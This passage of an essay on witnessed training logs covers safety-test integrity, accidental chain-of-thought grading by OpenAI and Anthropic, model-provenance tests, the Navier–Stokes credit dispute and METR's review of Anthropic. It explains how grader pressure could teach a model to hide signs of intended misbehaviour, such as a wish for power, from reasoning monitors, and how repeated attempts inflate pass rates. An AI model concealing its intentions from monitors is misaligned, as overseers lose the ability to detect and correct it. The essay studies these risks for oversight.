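The researchers also had to compress the model to 4 bits because the enclave had limited memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-size model, though part of the gap arose because the compressed model could process less text at once. It gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time, close to the full-size model's 2.6%. The design lets an enclave certify that it made the compressed model from the full-size one, so the developer can argue that the test results apply to both. The gap in general-knowledge scores gives regulators a reason to check that argument before accepting it.

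As with other protected hardware, everyone has to trust the manufacturer, in this case Amazon. A developer might also block the publication of a score it doesn't like. Schnabl and colleagues assume that nobody blocks messages between the parties, so a developer that cut the connection at the right moment could leave no trace of a failed test. Logging the start of each test would fix this, as it does for training runs.

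### Why the plan should come first

A genuine signed score can still mislead if the developer was free to repeat the test. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 95% of the time and must refuse at least 98 of 100 requests to pass. It has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer runs the test 20 times with fresh sets of requests, and every score is correctly signed and tied to the right weights, the chance of at least one pass is about 92%.

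To prevent this, the test plan that the developer logs in advance should set the pass mark and limit the number of attempts. It should also fix the hidden instructions, the filters and the random settings, since changing any of these can raise the score without changing the weights. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the agreement between the evaluator and the regulator fixes the test program and the questions, so the developer can't switch to an easier test after a bad result. The design does not limit the number of attempts.

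Plans will sometimes have to change, for example if a question turns out to contain a mistake. The developer can then log the change and the reason, and report the score under both versions of the plan.

### Tests that depend on how the model was trained

For some safety tests, an outsider has to know the model's training history as well as its hash. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and evaluators read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, which works only if the model has not learned to hide them. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good attempts, a grader (usually another model) scores each attempt. If the grader can see the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever the grader penalizes while still behaving the same way.

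OpenAI tries to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had failed to do so in some training runs, which it found by scanning earlier runs with a new automatic detection system. Several models were affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. The safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding it. Even well-informed outsiders could not tell from using OpenAI's models that OpenAI had made a similar mistake.

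OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

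OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood a week before publication. Redwood's review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the draft. The reviewer concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. Redwood could check whether OpenAI's conclusions followed from the results it presented, and it had no major objection to how OpenAI measures monitoring. The reviewer also found that crucial facts were missing, and OpenAI added most of them to its post.

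Redwood could not rule out small effects. OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to exclude a disagreement in 1% of cases, and even a weaker pressure might teach a model something over a very long training run. In Redwood's hypothetical example, the model mentions a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, the grader marks it down each time, and the model learns to stop mentioning it. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that this was unlikely but could not share the reason. Redwood also could not calculate whether the pressure was strong enough, because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning as a trade secret. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%.

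How convincing the case is depends on how much you trust OpenAI. Redwood found it very reasonable if the missing information was favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had reported selectively. With a witnessed training log, in which the training software recorded what each grader received and outsiders countersigned the hashes, OpenAI could have shown when the mistake began and which checkpoints it affected. An auditor with access to the entries could also have confirmed the 1.5%. Working out what the mistake did to the model would still have required experiments like the repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant.

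### When there is no log

Most released models come without a public training log. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights contain no built-in link to their training data. So someone who suspects that one model is a disguised copy of another has to compare the two models directly.

If both sets of weights are public, the comparison can be very accurate. Training begins from random values, so two models trained from scratch by different teams should have no matching pattern in their weights, even if they were trained on the same text. A model made by training another one further keeps much of the original pattern. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a statistical test based on this difference. The test shuffles the neurons (the small units in each layer) of one model many times and counts how often a shuffled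 copy resembles the other model as closely as the unshuffled version does. If none of 999 shuffled copies does, the probability of such a close match between independent models is at most 1 in 1,000. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 public models.

Someone who copies a model can defeat the simple version of the test by reordering the neurons, which moves the weights around without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that matches up the two models' neurons first. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but in their trials it still reliably identified related models, and could show which parts of a small Llama model Meta had taken from a larger one.

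Neither test is suited to finding distillation. A company that trains a new model on a competitor's answers starts from its own random weights, so any trace will be in the model's outputs, not in a copied pattern of weights. Tests on outputs are also the only option when the suspect model is available only over the internet, but they make more mistakes. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), send two models the same prompts and check whether they choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. They used this test on a collection of more than 600 models to find those adapted from another model's weights. Between 5% and 10% of the matches it reported were wrong, and it missed 10% to 20% of the real descendants. In ordinary use, where nearly all pairs of models are unrelated, a larger share of the reported matches would be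 wrong. Two models can also give similar answers because both learned from the same websites, including pages where people had posted a third model's answers.

A developer with a log of its own training can better test whether a suspect model was derived from its model, even if the suspect has no log. Language models tend to memorize text from late in their training better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi and colleagues measure how well the suspect model has memorized each piece of the developer's training data, and check whether this follows the order in which the developer used the data. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model's memorization should not follow that order. They tested more than 40 models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability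 of seeing so strong a match by chance was around one in 100 million or less. The developer would also have to prove that it had not made up the order afterwards to fit the suspect model. It could do so with a hash of the order published during training.

A dispute in South Korea shows how a careless comparison of weights can mislead. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation was serious because Solar's developer, Upstage, was taking part in a government programme to build Korean models from scratch. Ko's main evidence was that certain weights in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly in proportion, and close to 0 for typical unrelated weights.

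But these weights were a tiny part of the model that rescales signals between layers. Developers usually start them at 1 instead of at random values, and they tend to remain positive. If two lists contain only values around 1, give or take a tenth, their cosine similarity will be about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99, even if the lists are unrelated. Other programmers soon found similarly high scores between models that nobody believed were related.

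On 2 January Upstage showed its training records and intermediate checkpoints at a public session. Ko apologised the next day. Upstage could answer so quickly because it had kept the files, but the audience still had to trust the company about their dates.

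## What would a witnessed log have settled in the Navier–Stokes dispute?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In its example, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A computer had checked the proof in the language Lean, so the dispute that followed was mostly about where the proof came from. Two mathematicians had been pursuing a similar approach, partly with OpenAI's own software, and many people wondered whether their unpublished work had helped OpenAI.

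### The two accounts

The mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Buckmaster describes their project as a purely personal collaboration. They had worked on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. According to Quanta Magazine, even a tiny amount of friction makes a fluid behave very differently, so a result about the Euler equations is only a step towards one about Navier–Stokes. Their method, which applied a smooth outside force to the fluid, extended a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years using rougher forces. Throughout the project, Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. They also used Anthropic's Claude.

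| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose word the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their result on Euler with a force | Buckmaster's |
| 22 August | They finish checking it in Lean | Buckmaster's |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI's |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and starts its effort | OpenAI's |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI, who replies that day | Buckmaster's, though both sides should have the emails |
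| 5 September | OpenAI's model finishes the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI's |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and tells Buckmaster about the proof | OpenAI's for the check, both sides' for the conversation |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler result | Public |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | Public |

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumour was that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI set its new model to work on all the open ones, using large groups of agents (copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages). Nearly 100 agents first solved a different Euler problem, the one without an outside force, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed promising ideas between groups. The group that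 succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

These figures are consistent. Counting back 88 hours from any time on Saturday 5 September gives a start between 8 a.m. on Tuesday the 1st and 8 a.m. on Wednesday the 2nd. The Euler solution would have been ready on Thursday at the earliest, leaving at most about 38 hours to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes. But the figures all come from one party, so their consistency is not independent confirmation.

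Buckmaster says that OpenAI's staff first told him, on 6 September, that the model had simply been given the problem statement. During the conversation, colleagues sent corrections to Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician on the call, and it emerged that a whole team had been working on several problems with an enormous amount of computing. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions. OpenAI's staff told him that it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data, and that he is not accusing anyone.

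They also differ over what OpenAI offered. OpenAI says it proposed to publish at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off as an author, and asked why Buckmaster would want to ruin his career by going public. According to Gizmodo, Bubeck later apologised for that question, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". A training log could not settle what people said or meant on a call.

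### The first prompt and the rumour

The two sides agree that OpenAI sent its first prompt after the rumour reached it, but they have not established what the rumour contained. If OpenAI's staff had heard only that somebody had solved a Millennium problem, they had a reason to try but no help with the mathematics. If they had also heard that the solution used a smooth outside force, they had a valuable hint. Buckmaster was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof used such a force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. But the official statement of the problem lists four versions, two of which allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to its agents.

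A witnessed log of the prompts would have shown whether the versions with a force went out at the start or a few days later, how many agents worked on each, and how much guidance people gave. Such a log would have been small. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and a 32-byte hash of each would take up about 86 MB. Proving that any one message was in the log would take at most 22 hashes.

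OpenAI could still hash its stored messages, but that would only expose changes made after the hash. The company says it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all its prompts. If it had also sent them a single hash of the whole collection on 6 September, they could later have checked that nobody had altered the collection since then, even if they had never opened it.

The date of the finished proof has somewhat better support. On 6 September Bubeck's side told Alpöge by text message which two versions of the problem OpenAI had solved, so the pair can confirm that OpenAI claimed the result before they published anything, but not that it had the proof. Buckmaster was told that the proof ran to about 100 pages, while *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the length of the published version as 166 pages. A fuller write-up could easily explain the difference.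 Including the 64-character hash of the Lean file in the text message would have settled whether OpenAI had the proof by then.

A log of prompts would not show what the staff had heard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had acted on rumours on the internet. In the post *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026), a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, could trace the public rumour back only to 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it began work. Woit also found an account from 5 September that described private messages passed on at third hand. The best evidence here would be ordinary emails and chats, as in a patent derivation case, where it is crucial when an idea reached the other side. OpenAI could still produce them, and the people who sent them may have copies.

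Even a complete log of this effort would not rule out an earlier one. Woit thinks AI companies probably try new models on the Millennium problems regularly. Somebody at OpenAI could have typed the problem into a model in August, and nobody thought to log it. An inspector who accounted for the company's chips might notice 10,000 agents running but could not detect a single prompt.

### What the agents read and which model they ran on

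OpenAI says its agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster and Alpöge published nothing until 7 September, so if the proof was finished on the 5th, the agents could not have read the published papers. But they could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work, and perhaps online discussion of the rumour. A useful log would include a hash of the stored copy, made before the effort began, and an entry for each page an agent opened.

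To prove that a page was missing from the copy, OpenAI could sort the web addresses alphabetically before building the Merkle tree. It would then reveal the entries on either side of where the missing address would have been, with proofs that nothing lies between them. An auditor would have to confirm that the list was sorted. The method also works only for an exact address, so it would miss a copy of the same text on another site. If OpenAI still has the stored copy, it could build this tree now, but it could have deleted pages first.

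An outside archive has already supplied one useful record. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) reported that OpenAI replaced its paper at 19:09 GMT on the day it was published. The first version was one page shorter and did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Riehl relied on her memory and on copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The archive served as a witness, though it wasn't set up to witness proofs, because OpenAI could not change the archived copy when it changed its own. The archived copies cannot show whether the omission was an oversight or whether the agents had relied on the uncited papers. A log of the pages the agents opened would help answer the second question.

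The new model was also still in training during the effort, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version when one became available. At least two checkpoints therefore contributed, and they may have been trained on different data. If each message in the log had included a hash of the weights that generated it, an auditor could tell which checkpoint produced each idea.

If OpenAI kept both checkpoints, an auditor could probably work out which one wrote the messages. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the version that wrote a text should, on average, assign it a slightly higher probability than the other version does. The auditor could run both versions over a sample of the messages and compare the results. Repeating the search would be far less practical. Woit mentions an estimate that it cost more than $10 million, and because agents make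 random choices, a second attempt would take a different course even if it succeeded.

The dates are harder to reconstruct. On 21 September, OpenAI repeated in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that training began on 28 August, but this does not corroborate the date because it comes from the same party. The model was already performing exceptionally well by 1 September, and four days is far too short to train a leading model from scratch, so it probably started from weights that OpenAI already had. A log that began on 28 August would omit all the earlier training unless its first entry contained the hash of those weights and pointed to a log of how OpenAI had made them.

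### What the mathematicians had

OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve Euler with a force, so nobody has challenged their August dates. If somebody did, publication on 7 September would not prove those dates. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have proved them by publishing a hash of their Lean file on 22 August. Once they revealed the file, anyone could have run the Lean checker on it.

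A hash might also have spared them a rushed release. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and blamed outside pressure for the hurry. He would have preferred to spend weeks making them readable. They could have used a dated hash to establish what they had and then taken their time, if other mathematicians were willing to give credit on that basis. They also believed they had a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but held it back because its Lean check was unfinished. A hash of that draft would show what they had written, gaps included, but not that the argument worked.

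Their best existing evidence may be on OpenAI's servers, which hold dated copies of their drafts if the company has kept their Codex sessions. Courts worry about witnesses who stand to gain from supporting an inventor, but OpenAI would be supporting its rivals. Its records would therefore carry more weight than Anthropic's, since Alpöge works at Anthropic. Neither company's records would show whether an idea in the drafts had reached anyone else.

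### Why de-identified data is the hardest part

OpenAI said in its statement of 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. It also said that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. De-identified data has had names and other identifying details removed.

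Bubeck's denial at a press briefing concerned the first point. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes him saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." He added that the model had solved Euler in an entirely different way, though its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. A log of everyone who opened stored user sessions could support his denial. OpenAI may well have one for security reasons, but outsiders would have to trust that nobody had edited it unless they had countersigned it.

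Even if no employee reads a conversation, a model can still learn from it. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's default is that it may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but not on data from business accounts or from software that connects directly to its models. A blog post, *your data never left your computer* (2026), reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, confirmed that the company uses de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and said that every company with such models does the same. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust these companies' tools with unpublished discoveries.

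The easiest facts to check are what kind of accounts the pair had and whether they had opted out. Both sides could still look these up. Buckmaster says he pays for his group's tools from his research funds, but that doesn't establish either fact. If the accounts were excluded, OpenAI would only have to show that it had followed its own rules.

If Codex conversations were not excluded from training, even a perfect training log might not show whether a model had learned from one. Suppose a mathematician pastes a new argument into Codex. One program removes the name and account number. Another turns the conversation into a practice problem, an older model writes fifty solutions, and the new model trains on the best ten. The training log correctly lists the hashes of those ten solutions. The mathematician hashes the original draft, searches the log, and finds no match. The company cannot search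 by name either, because it deleted the name. OpenAI has not described its process in this detail, but a similar process could explain why the company could not rule the possibility out.

An auditor could search by content instead, if the mathematicians handed over their drafts and OpenAI its data. A long passage copied word for word would be strong evidence. A looser resemblance would be hard to interpret, because the mathematicians and the model could both have learned from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Finding nothing would be weak evidence, since an idea can survive a complete change of wording. Testing the model's checkpoints against its declared training data would not help much, because that method is bad at detecting extra data.

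The search would have to cover several models, because a useful sentence from the drafts could have entered through any of them. Codex combined the agents' best ideas, and GPT-6 Astra, a released model, did the Lean work. The new model had probably inherited weights from an earlier one.

If the auditor found the drafts in the training data, someone would still have to work out whether they made a difference. The direct test is to retrain the model without them and see whether it still produces the proof. OpenAI repeated some training to study its accidental grading of models' reasoning, but it was looking for a change in an average score. The proof is a single discovery by thousands of agents, and the retrained model's agents might fail to repeat it for reasons unrelated to the drafts.

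OpenAI went further on 9 September. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI told the *New York Times* "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. This denial covers the breakthrough of 15 August, probably the most valuable part of the project. It does not cover what he typed before about 9 July, although the project had been going for most of a year, and it does not mention Alpöge's prompts.

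The two statements are compatible. For example, if the newest user data in the model was more than two months old, OpenAI could confidently rule out recent prompts and still be unsure about older ones. A cut-off date like that is easy to log. If OpenAI had listed its data files with their collection dates, and outsiders had countersigned the list's hash before 1 September, an auditor could now compare the categorical denial with a record made before anyone had a reason to adjust it. A list produced today would be weaker evidence. An auditor could test it by re-execution, but that would work much better if someone outside OpenAI had held the checkpoints' hashes since August.

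In future, a developer could attach a code to each piece of user data, computed from the account number with a secret key, and keep it attached through every later step. Users could then find out on request which training examples were derived from their conversations. But anyone with the key could also link the data back to people, which de-identification is meant to prevent. A developer might reasonably decide it is safer to exclude unpublished research from training, and log that rule.

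### What mathematicians asked for

Woit proposed that mathematicians borrow a rule from experimental science and publish their methods along with their results. Here he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, and what prompts it had given the agents and when. He argued that this would settle priority, help others use the same methods, and let journals distinguish a result that took one line of prompting from one that took original human work.

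The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) was warmer, calling the result a milestone and joining in celebrating it. It also noted that the solution followed a strategy close to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and said that questions of authorship and credit needed resolving. It called outsiders' lack of access to the model a major problem, but did not ask OpenAI for records of how it had produced the proof.

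The most detailed request came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, and they chose to form an independent, unpaid group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they carry on, it wants them to publish the following for each result:

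- the model's name and the prompts
- a summary of the model's reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- an account of how the company came to use AI on that problem

For large batches, AGMAI also requests the number of problems of similar difficulty that the models failed to solve. It recommends repositories that no AI company controls and that record later changes, so everyone could see replacements like the one Riehl noticed. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to explain the rumour. But the list does not include training data, so it would not have answered Buckmaster's second question.

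Several readers of Woit's post objected that a checked proof needs no history. One pointed out that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to document how they got their ideas. Another asked why anyone should demand more of a language model than of a colleague.

A log would add nothing to the Lean check on whether the theorem is true. It matters for claims that the theorem cannot support, such as that the model worked with little human help or that it owed nothing to somebody's private drafts. People ask human mathematicians about such things too when there is a specific reason to. Peter Shor, commenting on the same post, recalled a researcher who heard about somebody's problem and general approach and soon afterwards posted a similar result. The person who had described the work could do little to correct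 the record. An AI company can more easily answer such suspicions because nearly everything its model reads and writes passes through machines that can keep a record.

OpenAI's next big release met some of the requests. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups and said it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The number of attempts is useful because it shows that most did not succeed. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which makes their history much simpler than that of the Navier–Stokes proof.

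OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes Lean versions of many proofs, estimates of the computing used, and 10 summaries of the model's reasoning. AGMAI had asked for a summary with every result. Ten summaries for 372 groups is a small sample, and OpenAI chose which ones to release. The papers are in a GitHub repository that OpenAI runs, with a procedure for revisions. OpenAI says it is still looking at alternatives hosted by the mathematical community, which would be safer as evidence because OpenAI can rewrite the history of its own repository.

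Better documentation would not satisfy everyone. The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's opening request, and it urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM 2026).

### Two proofs about four hours apart

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI published its own about four hours later. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables efficiently. The new proofs show that no comparable method exists for permanents, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any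 polynomial in the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that week that both proofs come with Lean versions.

The publication times show that Anthropic published first, but not which company had a proof first. OpenAI might have finished weeks earlier and been polishing the paper. Either company might have released its paper earlier than planned after hearing about the other's, or have started work because of a rumour, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. It is less likely that anyone read the first paper and produced a disguised version in four hours. The Lean work alone took 17 hours for Navier–Stokes, although a shorter proof could take less time.

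If each company had put the hash of its Lean file into a witnessed log on the day it finished, the entries would show which company finished first. But they would not show that the companies had worked independently, because even a two-day gap is long enough for one company to get a hint from the other's work. To show independence, each would need a dated record of its prompts and of what its staff had heard about the other's work.

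## Who could act as witness, and would courts and regulators accept the record?

An organisation that countersigns hashes needs an accurate clock and no stake in the result. To vouch for the accuracy of the entries, it also needs access to the company and the expertise to understand what it finds there. Few organisations are well placed to do both, so a developer would probably need more than one witness.

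### The candidates

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who have expertise, including knowledge of how tests of leading models go wrong, and who are independent, which rules out anyone who owns shares in the company or depends on it for money. American patent judges look for much the same qualities in an inventor's witness. A witness to an AI company's records also needs access, and for now the company mostly decides who gets it.

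The operators of public log witnesses are the most independent candidates. They see only hashes, so they need no knowledge of AI and the developer doesn't have to reveal any secrets to them, but they cannot vouch for an entry's contents.

Rival developers could also act as witnesses. OpenAI, for example, has no reason to help Anthropic backdate a log, and it would learn very little from a list of hashes. But no developer would let a rival read the entries themselves, and a rival might refuse to sign at an awkward moment, so any rival should be one of several countersigners.

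Cloud providers know how many chips a developer rented and for how long, so their invoices could support or contradict a log's account of the computing used in a run. *AIBoMGen* gives the training platform a bigger role, as a neutral observer of every job, and points out that popular commercial platforms such as Google Colab and Amazon SageMaker have no built-in way to track provenance. Cloud providers would find it hard to claim neutrality for the largest models, because Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and Google trains its own models on its own chips.

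Auditors are used to inspecting confidential records and publishing only a verdict. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, along with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. But a firm that depends on a developer for other business has a reason to keep that developer happy. What an auditor would check is also unclear. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A training log would help with the first problem, because an auditor can check an entry such as "test 7 on checkpoint 41, third attempt, 98% refused". It would not help much with the second, because someone would still have to judge whether a 98% refusal rate is reassuring.

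Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can test models and protect secrets without being paid by the developer. But they belong to governments that want AI companies to invest, and they compete with those companies for the same few experts. People also move between the two. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee objected when the chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, took a senior lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep the ARIA post. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), calls this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA doesn't test models, but an institute that does would need firm rules about such moves.

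| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Access | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log operators | High | No knowledge of AI needed | Hashes only | Dates, and exposing split views |
| Rival developers | Opposed interests, which helps against backdating | High | Hashes only | One countersignature among several |
| Cloud providers | Doubtful if they own part of the developer | High on machines, lower on safety tests | Billing and chip use | Checking the total amount of computing |
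| Auditing and consulting firms | Usually paid by the developer | Strong on procedure | Set by contract | Checking that staff followed the logging rules |
| Outside evaluators | Good if unpaid, but reliant on the developer's goodwill | High | Whatever the developer allows | Judging what the records mean |
| Government institutes | No payment from the developer, but political pressure | High in a few countries | Mostly voluntary | Reading material too secret for others |

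### METR at Anthropic

The fullest recent example of a human witness is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates leading AI models. In 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from 12 August to 29 October, occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff, and included interviews with about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

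METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

METR could do several things that no countersigning computer can, such as comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would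 have told readers more. A log witness would have countersigned the hashes of both versions without comparing their contents.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a disagreement that matters for the company's safety policy.

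People can also ask why something happened, which a log of checkpoints would not show, and discount a poor answer. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because a researcher who feels faster may still have to wait for a training run. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

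### What readers still have to trust

METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said the details could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

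Anyone relying on METR's account also has to trust Anthropic to some extent. METR worked from the company's records and interviews with its staff, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. It was better placed than the witnesses in *Hahn v. Wong*, because it could question the people who had run the experiments and compare different sets of figures. But if Anthropic had left a bad run out of its records, METR might well have missed it. A witnessed log made before the visit would have given METR something to check the files against.

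It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have welcomed a finding that it is improving twice as fast as before, since this could please its investors and also worry regulators. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company broadly agrees with the conclusions. METR's finding that the public August report could have been clearer is easier to believe, because Anthropic had little reason to want that finding published.

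The terms of METR's other work for Anthropic varied a good deal:

- In an updated review of a report from February 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.
- In September, for an assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.
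- In October, for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication altogether. It made no redactions, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic has since offered METR more access and independence. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. A reader who sees only "reviewed by METR" cannot tell which of these arrangements applied, so a witness's statement should always include the terms of the review.

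The redactions soon became a political issue. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic could have reason to keep material from the public and still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

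A hash would make such a confidential copy more useful. METR could split its unredacted report into passages, add a long random number to each, hash them, and publish the root of the resulting Merkle tree beside the redacted version. If Byrne's committee later received a copy, it could check that the text had not changed since METR finished it in November. Once a passage no longer needed to be secret, Anthropic could reveal it and its random number while the others stayed hidden. METR could do the same with a list of the files it read. The public would learn nothing extra on the day of publication, but the company could not later replace the evidence without being detected.

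### What American courts accept

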